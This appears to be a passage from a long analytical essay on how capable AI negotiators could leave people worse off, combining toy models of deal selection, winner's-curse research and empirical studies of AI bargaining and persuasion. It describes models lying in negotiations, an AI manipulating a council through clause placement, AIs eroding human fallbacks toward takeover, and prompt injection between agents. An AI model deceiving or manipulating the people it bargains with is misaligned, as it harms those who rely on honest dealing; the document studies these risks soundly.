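The ten-clause contract described earlier has enough versions for the second row to apply. The veto still cuts the worst loss by roughly 40%. If better judgement halved the city's errors, its loss from the worst acceptable-looking deal in a million would fall further by a similar proportion, from 3.0 to 1.8.

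In this model, the worst deals look only slightly beneficial. A deal that would leave the city worse off by 3 appears, on average, to benefit it by about 0.3, because an error large enough to make the deal look wonderful would be much rarer still. A council wary of offers that seem too good to be true would therefore accept it.

An AI that aims only to make the city lose is an extreme case. If the operator's gain were unrelated to the city's, the deal the AI chose from those that looked acceptable would be worth about 0.6 to the city on average. If the two gains had a correlation of −0.5, the city would lose about 0.5 when the AI searched a thousand deals and about 1 when it searched a million. At −0.2, the city would gain slightly from the smaller search and about nothing from the larger one. A conflict of interest mild enough to be harmless with a human negotiator can therefore become harmful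 with one that searches more widely.

Two of the model's assumptions make the losses in the table too high. It treats every candidate deal as an independent draw, but a million versions of one contract share most of their clauses and may contain no more variety than a few thousand unrelated deals. It also assumes that people overlook large harms as easily as small ones, when large harms are probably easier to notice. A third assumption could make the losses too low, because the model fixes the size of people's errors in advance, while a proposer who controls anchors and salience can make those errors larger.

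It also assumes that the AI makes no mistakes, which is not true of present models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports sealed-bid auctions in which language models bid for an item worth the same to all of them. The model that most overestimated the item's value tended to win, and the winner lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. A negotiator with that weakness would sometimes pick a deal that harmed its own operator.

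### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made an early version of the selection argument in 2014. He imagined a malicious AI confined to answering questions. People ask it to design possible futures, inspect the designs, and approve one, which then comes about exactly as designed. The AI controls only which futures it shows them. Armstrong argued that it would design a "siren world", a future that seems irresistible but hides something terrible. A whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks people could run, so it could easily contain harm that no check would find.

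He also argued that the trap can arise without anyone designing it. Anyone who searched all possible futures for the one that looked best when inspected would end up with a "marketing world", which is very good at seeming good but may be bad in every other way.

The toy model gives a more hopeful result, with the best-looking deal still worth half of what it seems, because it assumes that true values and errors both follow bell curves. If huge errors are instead much more common than huge true values, the best-looking deal from a vast search looks good almost entirely because of error, and on average it is worth no more than a deal picked at random. Nobody has measured which assumption fits thirty-year contracts. People's errors about familiar purchases may well be modest, but huge errors are easier to imagine about something that no city has tried.

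Armstrong's remedy was to search less, or to pick at random among options that are good enough. Critics replied that accepting a lower standard doesn't improve an option in the respects that nobody checks. In the toy model, a deal picked at random from those that look acceptable is worth only 0.6 to the city. The city also can't easily use this remedy when the AI does the searching.

### What an offer reveals

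If the council in the toy model knew that the AI wanted it to lose, it would refuse every deal, since the AI's proposing a deal would be the best evidence against accepting it. Even with a less hostile AI, the council should lower its estimate of every offer somewhat. The model assumes that the council does neither, which may underestimate how cautious councils are.

People are at least vaguely aware of the problem. Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* describes someone who buys a rug for much less than expected and feels uneasy, because the seller's acceptance suggests that the rug isn't very good. But people tend to neglect what acceptance suggests when they have to include it in a calculation. The best-known demonstration is William Samuelson and Max Bazerman's "acquiring a company" problem, which Thaler (1988) reprints in full in *The Winner's Curse*.

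You are bidding for an oil company whose value depends on a drilling project. Each share is worth between $0 and $100 to its present owners, with every value equally likely. Whatever that value is, the share is worth 50% more to you. You have to bid before the drilling results come in, but the owners will know them before they answer, and will accept any bid that at least matches the value to them.

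Every bid above zero loses money on average, even though every sale would move the company to someone who values it more. Suppose you bid $60 a share. The owners accept only if a share is worth $60 or less to them, so when they accept, it is worth $30 on average to them and $45 to you, and you lose an average of $15. In general, a successful bid of *B* buys something worth ¾*B* to you on average. Most people instead reason that a share is worth $50 on average to the owners and $75 to the buyer, so a bid between the two should leave both sides better off.

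Over 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75. Experience hardly helped. In another experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result after each one. Five learned to bid $1 or less, but the others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slowly towards the end.

People seem to bid too much because they struggle to reason about what will be true *if* the bid succeeds, even when there is no seller whose thinking they could overlook. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, replaced the seller with 100 face-down cards. Participants made a bid and then picked a card, under the same rules, and they still bid too much. When Charness and Levin turned the choices into simple lotteries with the odds worked out, about 80% chose correctly. Martínez-Marquina,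 Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, found that uncertainty accounts for a substantial part of the difficulty, beyond the number of possible values that people have to consider.

A council receives the AI's offer instead of making one, but it needs the same kind of reasoning. It has to ask what is likely to be true of a contract that a well-informed operator is keen to sign. Professional experience may not help here. Thaler describes construction managers who did no better than students in a laboratory auction, apparently because the rules of thumb that protected them at work didn't fit an unfamiliar setting.

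Human negotiators often fail to take full advantage of knowing more than the other side. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, found that informed sellers who could name a price did not make full use of what they knew. A superhuman negotiator presumably would, so people's experience of bargaining with each other may make them too relaxed about the risk.

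### When each deal worsens the next

Even a city that judges each deal correctly when it signs can lose over a series of deals if each one weakens its fallback for the next.

Suppose the city first hires the operator to do repairs and lets its own engineers go. Five years later it needs a new contract and has nobody to do the work, so refusing would be costly. It signs again and also hands over the control software. The figures below are illustrative. They are in millions of dollars over each five-year term, relative to where the city started.

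| Contract | Fallback when the city signs | Value of the contract | Gain over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | −10 | −6 | 4 |
| Third | −20 | −16 | 4 |

Each time it signs, the city gains 4 compared with refusing, but it loses 18 over the fifteen years. A council that looked ahead would count the later losses against the first contract and turn it down. But looking ahead may not help if enough neighbouring cities sign, because independent grid engineers could leave the region, and the city's fallback would then drop to −10 whether or not it had signed the first contract.

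Mohseni (2026) makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed now. That can be less than it had before the two sides met, so both can welcome a deal that leaves one worse off than if the other had never existed.

Mohseni's model measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the world's resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, both are 1 and welfare is 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. But an AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than their cooperation is worth to it. If it could produce 85% of its output without them, it will give up at most 15% of the resources, so their welfare will be at most 0.53.

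Now suppose that a breakdown in talks would cost people 30% of what they used to have, so that their fallback is 0.44. Both sides then prefer any agreement between 0.44 and 0.53 to a breakdown, but every such agreement leaves people with less than the 0.63 they used to have. Nobody in this example misjudges anything. People can still veto any deal that is worse for them than a breakdown, but a breakdown would now leave them worse off than they used to be.

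Even if a breakdown involved no violence, an AI could lower people's fallback by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni concedes that people would keep their old standard of living if the AI could get what it wanted without affecting anything they have. Mohseni also assumes, without proving it, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, and that people will find it harder to harm its interests.

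### Shared interests and gains from trade

The third premise, that interests partly conflict, is the easiest to attack. If an AI wanted people to do well, its wide search would find them better deals than any human could. Mohseni's model allows for this by letting the AI give some weight to human welfare. How much weight is enough depends on what the AI could do with the resources it gives up. For an AI with open-ended goals, the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, so it would have to care about almost nothing else. If its goals are easy to satisfy, a much smaller weight is enough.

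Even parties with opposed goals can gain from trading. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that people and AIs have more to gain from trade than from conflict. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, while an ordinary exchange is worth 3 to each side. But exchanges can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained more than it would have from an attack.

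They also argue that people could have something to sell to an AI that is better than they are at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live, such as energy, because what they use would then be worth more to the AI than their work. Mohseni adds that people's contribution has to be worth more than the share of resources they need, and that people who can all do the same job will undercut each other.

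This is a good reply to the fear that an AI would attack people, but it only partly answers the selection argument. Salib and Goldstein assume that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. In their example, a buyer pays 3 for goods worth 6. If the goods only seem to be worth 6 and are actually worth 2, the buyer loses 1 on every exchange while believing that each one brings a gain of 3. The seller receives 3 either way. Peace depends on what the buyer thinks the goods are worth, so it can last while the buyer grows poorer.

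Salib and Goldstein discuss a version of the worsening fallback in which an AI of moderate power might trade peacefully, use the proceeds to become much stronger, and then no longer need anyone's cooperation. They propose legal duties to prevent this, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that deals between people tend to work when neither side could be sure of winning a fight, and that this balance may not exist with a sufficiently capable AI.

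### Reputation, rivals and refusal

An operator that harms one city risks losing the business of others. This should protect cities well against harms that appear quickly and have an obvious cause, but less well against harms that appear late or are hard to trace to the contract. Suppose an overlooked cost earns the operator an extra $20 million today, and discovery would lose it $100 million of future business. If the harm takes 25 years to appear, an operator that discounts the future at 3% a year counts that loss as $48 million. If the chance that anyone traces the harm to the contract is only one in five, the expected loss is under $10 million, and the operator comes out ahead. An operator that didn't discount the future at all would just break even, so the patience that helps an AI in bargaining would help the city here.

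Rival AIs offer stronger protection, at least in the toy model. Suppose the hostile AI searches a million deals, while a competitor searches only a thousand and offers the one that looks best to the city. If the competitor's deal seems to be worth 4.6, the hostile AI has only about a one-in-six chance of finding a harmful deal that looks better. This protection works even if the competitor cares only about winning the contract, as long as deals that look good to the city usually are good. It weakens when the city's errors can be extreme or when every bidder benefits from the same blind spot.

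The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is also cautiously optimistic about rivalry, but for different reasons. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong to punish. If people can move to a rival's territory, it will limit what it takes from them so that they stay. If they can't leave, a patient superintelligence will still leave them enough to keep producing, as a sensible autocrat would. If it has no long-term interest in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it pays them in advance. People fare worse in each successive case, but they avoid catastrophe in all three.

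These checks all depend on people noticing what they lose. A family that knows how much its ruler takes can compare rulers and move, but the selection argument is about losses the family would not notice when making that comparison.

The human side could also refuse any deal that it can't assess. A cautious city might allow for error by rejecting every deal that doesn't seem to be worth at least 2. In the toy model, the worst deal in a million that still looked acceptable would then be worth −1.8 instead of −3.0. But the same rule would apply to honest proposers. If they sent the city deals at random, it would forgo 63% of the gains from accepting every deal that looked better than no deal.

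The missed gain is even starker in "Acquiring a company". The only safe bid is zero, yet if every sale went ahead the company would gain $25 a share in value on average. By bidding zero, the uninformed buyer avoids a loss, but the two sides together miss the whole gain. Mohseni finds the same waste on a larger scale. People who expect a worse bargain once AI becomes stronger may halt its development, even when some later agreement would leave both sides better off than halting. A credible promise from the AI to honour such an agreement would solve the problem, but people have little reason to believe a promise that the AI will later be strong enough to break.

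Refusing is therefore a sensible policy when the city's present position is tolerable and the contract is hard to undo, but a poor one for a city whose grid is failing or for patients waiting for a drug that only an AI knows how to make.

### Does free acceptance settle the matter?

An operator accused of harming the city can argue that the council saw every clause and signed without being threatened. Whether that defence works depends partly on what the city's position is compared with.

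Contract C leaves the city 15 better off than it was, but 45 worse off than it would have been under contract D. The city's complaint, if it has one, is that the operator exploited it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s "Exploitation" opens by defining exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The current entry distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from exploitation that benefits both parties. A factory that pays very low wages to people who have no better job available may be an example of the second kind.

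The second kind is not obviously wrong. The main defence, which Richard calls the "nonworseness claim" in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, is that an employer who was free not to hire anyone does nothing wrong by offering a job that leaves both sides better off. By the same reasoning, if the operator was free to ignore the city, the city can hardly object to gaining 15.

Such a deal might still be unfair because of its price. According to Richard, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer popularised the idea that exploitation is a kind of disequilibrium price, which arises when a market is defective. On this view, the city was exploited if it paid more than it would have in a market with well-informed buyers and competing sellers. This test suits a grid contract quite well, since several firms could run a grid. It is harder to apply to a deal that only one AI in the world could have designed,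 because it isn't clear what a competitive price would be.

Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This isn't wrong by definition, but it is usually degrading to them. An AI that relied on a council's habit of neglecting distant costs would be exploiting the council in this sense, even at a fair price.

The nonworseness claim doesn't help the operator defend the contract that leaves the city 5 worse off, because the city lost by the deal. The operator has to rely on consent alone, and the council consented to a contract that it had misunderstood. People often accept responsibility for their own bad bargains. Someone who overpays at an auction usually can't claim the money back. That seems fair when the other side had no part in the mistake, but less fair when the other side chose the deal because of it.

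Accounts of manipulation disagree about such a case. If manipulation means bypassing someone's reason, the operator probably didn't manipulate the council, which read the contract, debated it and acted on its own reasons. The philosopher Robert Noggle defends another account, on which a manipulator tries to get someone to make what the manipulator regards as a mistake, such as giving a consideration less weight than it deserves. On his account, an AI that knew the lock-in clause mattered and put it where the council would underrate it would be manipulating the council, even if every word was true.

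An AI that merely searches for the most profitable contract the council will sign may have learned from past votes which contracts pass, without having any view about whether councils weigh lock-in correctly. On Noggle's account, it would then not be manipulating anyone, although it might pick the same contract as a manipulative AI and cost the city the same amount. A council that wants to avoid the loss therefore has little reason to treat the two AIs differently, even though someone who cares mainly about blame will.

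The city's worsening fallback is a further problem for the operator's defence. By the third contract, the city gains 4 by signing, so the operator can say that it improved the city's position. But the nonworseness claim compares the deal with what would have happened if the operator had stayed away, and the city has no engineers or control software because of the operator's first two contracts. If the operator foresaw this when it drafted them, it is selling the city a remedy for a problem it helped to create.

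## How well do language models negotiate, with people and with each other?

The selection argument depends on an AI knowing far more about each deal than the people it bargains with. Experiments can partly show how close current models come to this, but researchers have mostly measured how well a model splits a known surplus with its opponent, because that is easier to score than how well it decides what a deal should contain.

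### Business students against GPT-5

The PieArena benchmark includes two exercises in which people bargain with a model. Zhu and colleagues ran both with students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The students knew their opponent was an AI. They exchanged messages for up to six rounds with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Each side knew its own payoffs and BATNA but not the other's.

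In an exercise called Main Street, the student sold a small property to GPT-5, with only the price to negotiate. GPT-5 could pay up to $200,000 more than the least the student could accept. In the 68 deals that Zhu and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 gained $120,551 of this on average and the student $79,449, which gives the 60.3% share mentioned earlier. The average price was therefore about $20,500 below the price that would have split the gain evenly.

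In the other exercise, Hire Talent, the two sides negotiate a job offer with seven terms, including salary, start date and location. Both sides can gain by trading one term for another. In 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's average share runs from 37% to 55%. Forty deals are enough to detect a moderate advantage for either side, but not a small one.

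The result is a little surprising because extra issues hurt the tenants in the lease experiment. Those tenants had little time, however, while the students did the exercise at home and had a semester of training and a lesson on trading across issues just beforehand. Training and time may offset much of the overload, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The Main Street result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Zhu and colleagues did not have students play Main Street against each other, so nobody knows how two people would have split the money. In a similar exercise, where models haggled over a contractor's price for a job, statistical estimates imply that the model in one of the two roles gets about 62% of the surplus when both are equally skilled. That is as large as GPT-5's advantage over the students.

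Still, GPT-5 won in Main Street as a buyer, which may be the harder role there. In the Yale tournament, sellers came out ahead when a model bargained with itself.

The rewards may have made the students too keen to settle. Course credit, individual feedback and a required written analysis of their own performance gave them reason to take the exercise seriously. But the cash prize was a $200 lottery for completed deals, so a better price didn't improve a student's chance of winning, and walking away could only reduce it. In reply to worries about incentives, Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments, which found that financial rewards made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. They also cite research in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students.

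### Finding joint gains

The students did bargain with each other in a third exercise, SnyderMed, another job offer with several terms. Zhu and colleagues found that the 23 pairs of students reached, on average, 87.4% of the largest possible joint surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, while two copies of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 75.4%. Of the 13 models tested, three did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse.

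The weaker models improved when they wrote private notes before each message. They first summarised the offers so far and guessed which terms the other side cared about most, then planned their next move. With both steps, no model did significantly worse than the students and five did better. The first step alone produced significant gains in 3 of 12 models, and adding the plan raised this to 6. This is consistent with the Salesforce experiments, in which models understood the other side's priorities but lacked a plan for using them. GPT-5 gained little from the notes. It wrote them in half of the Main Street sessions, and its share was 62% with them and 58% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

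These 13 models were far from typical. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, of which 232 ran reliably. Each of those then bargained with itself six times over the sale of a site. The buyer insisted on full freedom to use the site and the seller insisted on preserving its current use, so no negotiation should have ended in a deal, but 83 models made one at least once. Only 20 of the remaining 149 then got through six rounds of SnyderMed without breaking a rule, disagreeing about what they had agreed, or failing to beat a BATNA. Fewer than one in ten of the 232 passed both tests, so most would have been risky for whoever they represented.

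### How much does lying help?

The models told many lies. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts of negotiations between models, along with the instructions each side was given, and flag false statements of fact, such as an invented approval from a boss or a false claim about one's own BATNA. The table shows some results for models that bargained without notes, each against the 12 others.

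| Model | Share of surplus, price only | Share of surplus, several issues | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Lies per 100 messages, several issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 55.7% | 29 | 20 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 55.7% | 55.1% | 23 | 16 |
| Grok-4 | 52.8% | 51.7% | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 49.8% | 35 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7% | 58.9% | 36 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7% | 53.6% | 50 | 23 |

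Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because sellers' claims about costs and buyers' claims about rival quotes are hard to check.

Lying seems to have helped the models very little. In deals with several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a gain of only about 3 percentage points of the surplus, and most differences in lying were smaller than one lie per message. Google's Gemini-3-Pro told 48 lies per 100 messages in these exercises, three times as many as Grok-4.1-Fast, but took 56% of the surplus to Grok's 55%. So a rule against lying would probably have reduced these models' shares only slightly, and it wouldn't have protected their opponents much.

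This is only an association, and the counts are rough. GPT-5's counts matched those of two human readers fairly well (correlation 0.755), but eight models judging the same transcripts agreed with each other only weakly. The models may also lie at a different rate when they bargain with people.

The table also suggests that skill at haggling over a price doesn't carry over to other negotiations. Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share of any model when there were several issues, but ranked eleventh of 13 on price alone. Newer models don't always claim more, either. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 but took 12 points less in the price exercise. The newest of the 13 models, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how the best current models bargain.

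When models haggled over price without notes, the estimates imply that the first speaker would get 46% of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent in an evenly matched role. This slight disadvantage seems at odds with the research on first offers, but it doesn't show that anchoring failed, because the first speaker doesn't have to name a price.

### When models bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among 69 staff volunteers in December 2025. Each received $100 and told Claude, Anthropic's model, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to bargain. Their Claude agents then posted listings and haggled in an office messaging service without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the staff later exchanged the goods. Each person had an AI acting for them, but someone with a weak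 agent could still face a stronger one.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because all four versions had the same people and goods, and the weaker model was assigned at random, the experiment is better evidence than PieArena of how much a stronger model benefits the person it represents.

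For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of the gaps were much larger. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while a Haiku agent listed it at $40 and sold it for $35 after a buyer bargained. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did.

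The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they gave an average of 4.05 to Opus's deals and 4.06 to Haiku's. Anthropic also looked at 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing their results from all four markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that favourable to Opus would happen about one time in six.

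One reason is that the average person took part in about five deals, so a weaker agent might have cost them around $14 over the week in worse prices. Another is that each market produced different trades, and someone could reasonably prefer a bundle that cost slightly more but contained better things. A council would presumably examine a thirty-year contract more carefully than these volunteers examined a difference of a few dollars. But the volunteers could compare their result with three others, while the council in the grid example never sees contract D.

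Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the price. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap. Buyers who gave it didn't pay significantly less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a sequel in which agents traded books. Staff in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. The agents' preferences matched those of the people they represented on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

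Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. It concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An AI negotiating against people would also be limited by knowing too little about them, as in the theory of veto bargaining. But a five-minute chat about books is a weak test of what an AI could learn from years of council minutes.

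Anthropic then reran each book market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first project, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

### Warmth and dominance

A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the same model throughout and varied only the instructions. It drew entrants from more than 40 countries and involved more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), covers about 120,000 of these negotiations and describes the method in more detail.

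Each of the 253 entrants in that version wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, which roughly means assertiveness.

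Many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan. In fact, warm agents earned more points in the lease and job negotiations, because they were more likely to reach a deal at all. Among negotiations that did end in a deal, warm agents claimed less than cold ones and dominant agents claimed more. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its deals and takes 48% of the surplus in each, while a cold one closes 70% and takes 55%. The warm agent averages 43% of the available surplus and the cold one 38.5%. (These figures are invented to show how the two effects combine.)

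PieArena shows a similar pattern in completed deals. Models that a judge rated as better to do business with tended to take slightly less of the surplus. GPT-5 was an exception, with one of the best ratings and the largest share overall.

Warmth therefore helps an agent mainly by making the other side less likely to refuse a deal. Both sides benefit when the deal is good, but a council that finds the AI pleasant may also be more willing to accept a poor deal, even if the AI doesn't press any harder.

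The competition is weaker evidence about people. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The satisfaction scores came from the other agents. Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the agents' ratings and those of people who bargained with the same agents, so the agents' ratings predict only about 29% of the variation in people's ratings. Prompt injection, in which an agent slips commands into its messages to make the other model misbehave, was also effective in the competition, but a person would just find such a message odd.

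Differences between the two studies could explain why instructions mattered in the MIT competition but hardly mattered in Anthropic's markets. The MIT entrants were competing for prizes and had several days to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's volunteers mostly just mentioned a preferred style in an interview. The MIT agents all used the same model, so only their instructions could set them apart, and the very large number of negotiations made even small effects detectable.

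### What a fixed list of terms leaves out

PieArena and the MIT competition fixed in advance what the parties could negotiate about. Neither side could gain by leaving out a good option, because both had the full list of terms. A model that thought of an eighth term for the job offer would have earned no points for it. If it had presented the new term as a fact to gain leverage, the judge in PieArena would have recorded a lie. So these tests measure how well a model claims surplus, but give it almost no chance to show whether it can control an agenda.

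The score sheets also removed most of the danger that the selection argument describes. Each student could work out exactly what any deal was worth, so *V′* equalled *V* unless they made an arithmetic mistake. A real council has no score sheet and has to estimate the cost of lock-in.

Some models made mistakes even with the score sheet. GPT-4.1 correctly reported the value of its own deal only 5.4% of the time. In negotiations with several issues, about 3% of its deals broke the rule that neither side should end up below its BATNA. The share rose to 10% when it wrote notes, perhaps because the extra text made the sums harder to track.

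In one PieArena exercise, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment, plus a bonus if regulators approve the invention. The inventor is optimistic about approval and the firm is not. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 80% and the firm puts it at 20%. A $10 million bonus then seems worth $8 million to the inventor and seems to cost the firm only $2 million, so including it appears to create $6 million of value. If the firm is right, the inventor will get only $2 million from the bonus on average. But the exercise scores each side by its own beliefs, so a proposer that exploited the inventor's optimism would appear to have created value for both.

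Anthropic's first market was more open. The agents wrote their own listings, chose which goods to pursue and could suggest swaps. One arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. However, the agents worked from what people had said they wanted, and Anthropic compared only prices, numbers of deals and satisfaction. Those measures would not reveal whether an agent had failed to mention a better trade.

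The volunteers also rated their deals before they received the goods, so their ratings reflect perceived value. When they met to exchange the goods, one of them found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That mistake was obvious at once, but none of these experiments would have revealed a harm that took thirty years to appear.

Fewer restrictions don't always help the AI. In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with far more freedom than a benchmark allows. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because mischievous employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

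## What do experiments on persuasion and steering by AI show?

Experiments on persuasion and steering come closer to testing control over what people consider than negotiation benchmarks do. In some experiments an AI argues for a view, and in others it arranges what people see, for example by ordering a list or deciding how fully to describe each item. There are more studies of arguing, and they are larger, but the studies of arranging are more informative about agenda control.

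### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for about nine minutes. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a short message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

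The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Accuracy suffered, however. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed facts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An AI that never lied would therefore probably keep most of its influence, which fits the weak link between lying and surplus in PieArena.

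Giving models information about a person's views or background made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier and much smaller experiment, had suggested a larger effect. In it, 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 82% higher than after a debate with a person, which would turn an even chance into about 65%. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger study deserves more weight, but neither tested whether such information helps a model predict the worst deal someone would accept, which is what a negotiator would mainly use it for.

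In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned bonuses for changing minds. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching sessions that showed the debaters what the AI would have written in their place produced no clear improvement.

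The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. More claims may persuade people because their effects add up, because one of them is more likely to suit the listener, or because they give the impression of a strong case. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

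In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had already found a model more persuasive than people paid to persuade, and linked part of its advantage to emphatic wording. That explanation may not be general, because the AI in the contest with debaters used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found models no better than human communicators, and attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context.

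### Opinions, signatures and donations

A council can change its mind about a contract without signing it, so in a negotiation, effects on behaviour matter more than effects on opinion. In the last of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

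In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not lead to the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

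The correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was close to zero, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. If the same holds for contracts, it might be easier for an AI to hurry a council that is already inclined to sign than to win over a hostile one.

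People can also find an AI's advice convincing without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but average donations did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no discussion. The AI had no instructions to push for either side, and when it suggested an amount, its average suggestion was almost the same as the human advisers'. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an AI that is trying to get its way, but it shows that people's ratings of an AI are a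 poor guide to its influence.

### What developers test for

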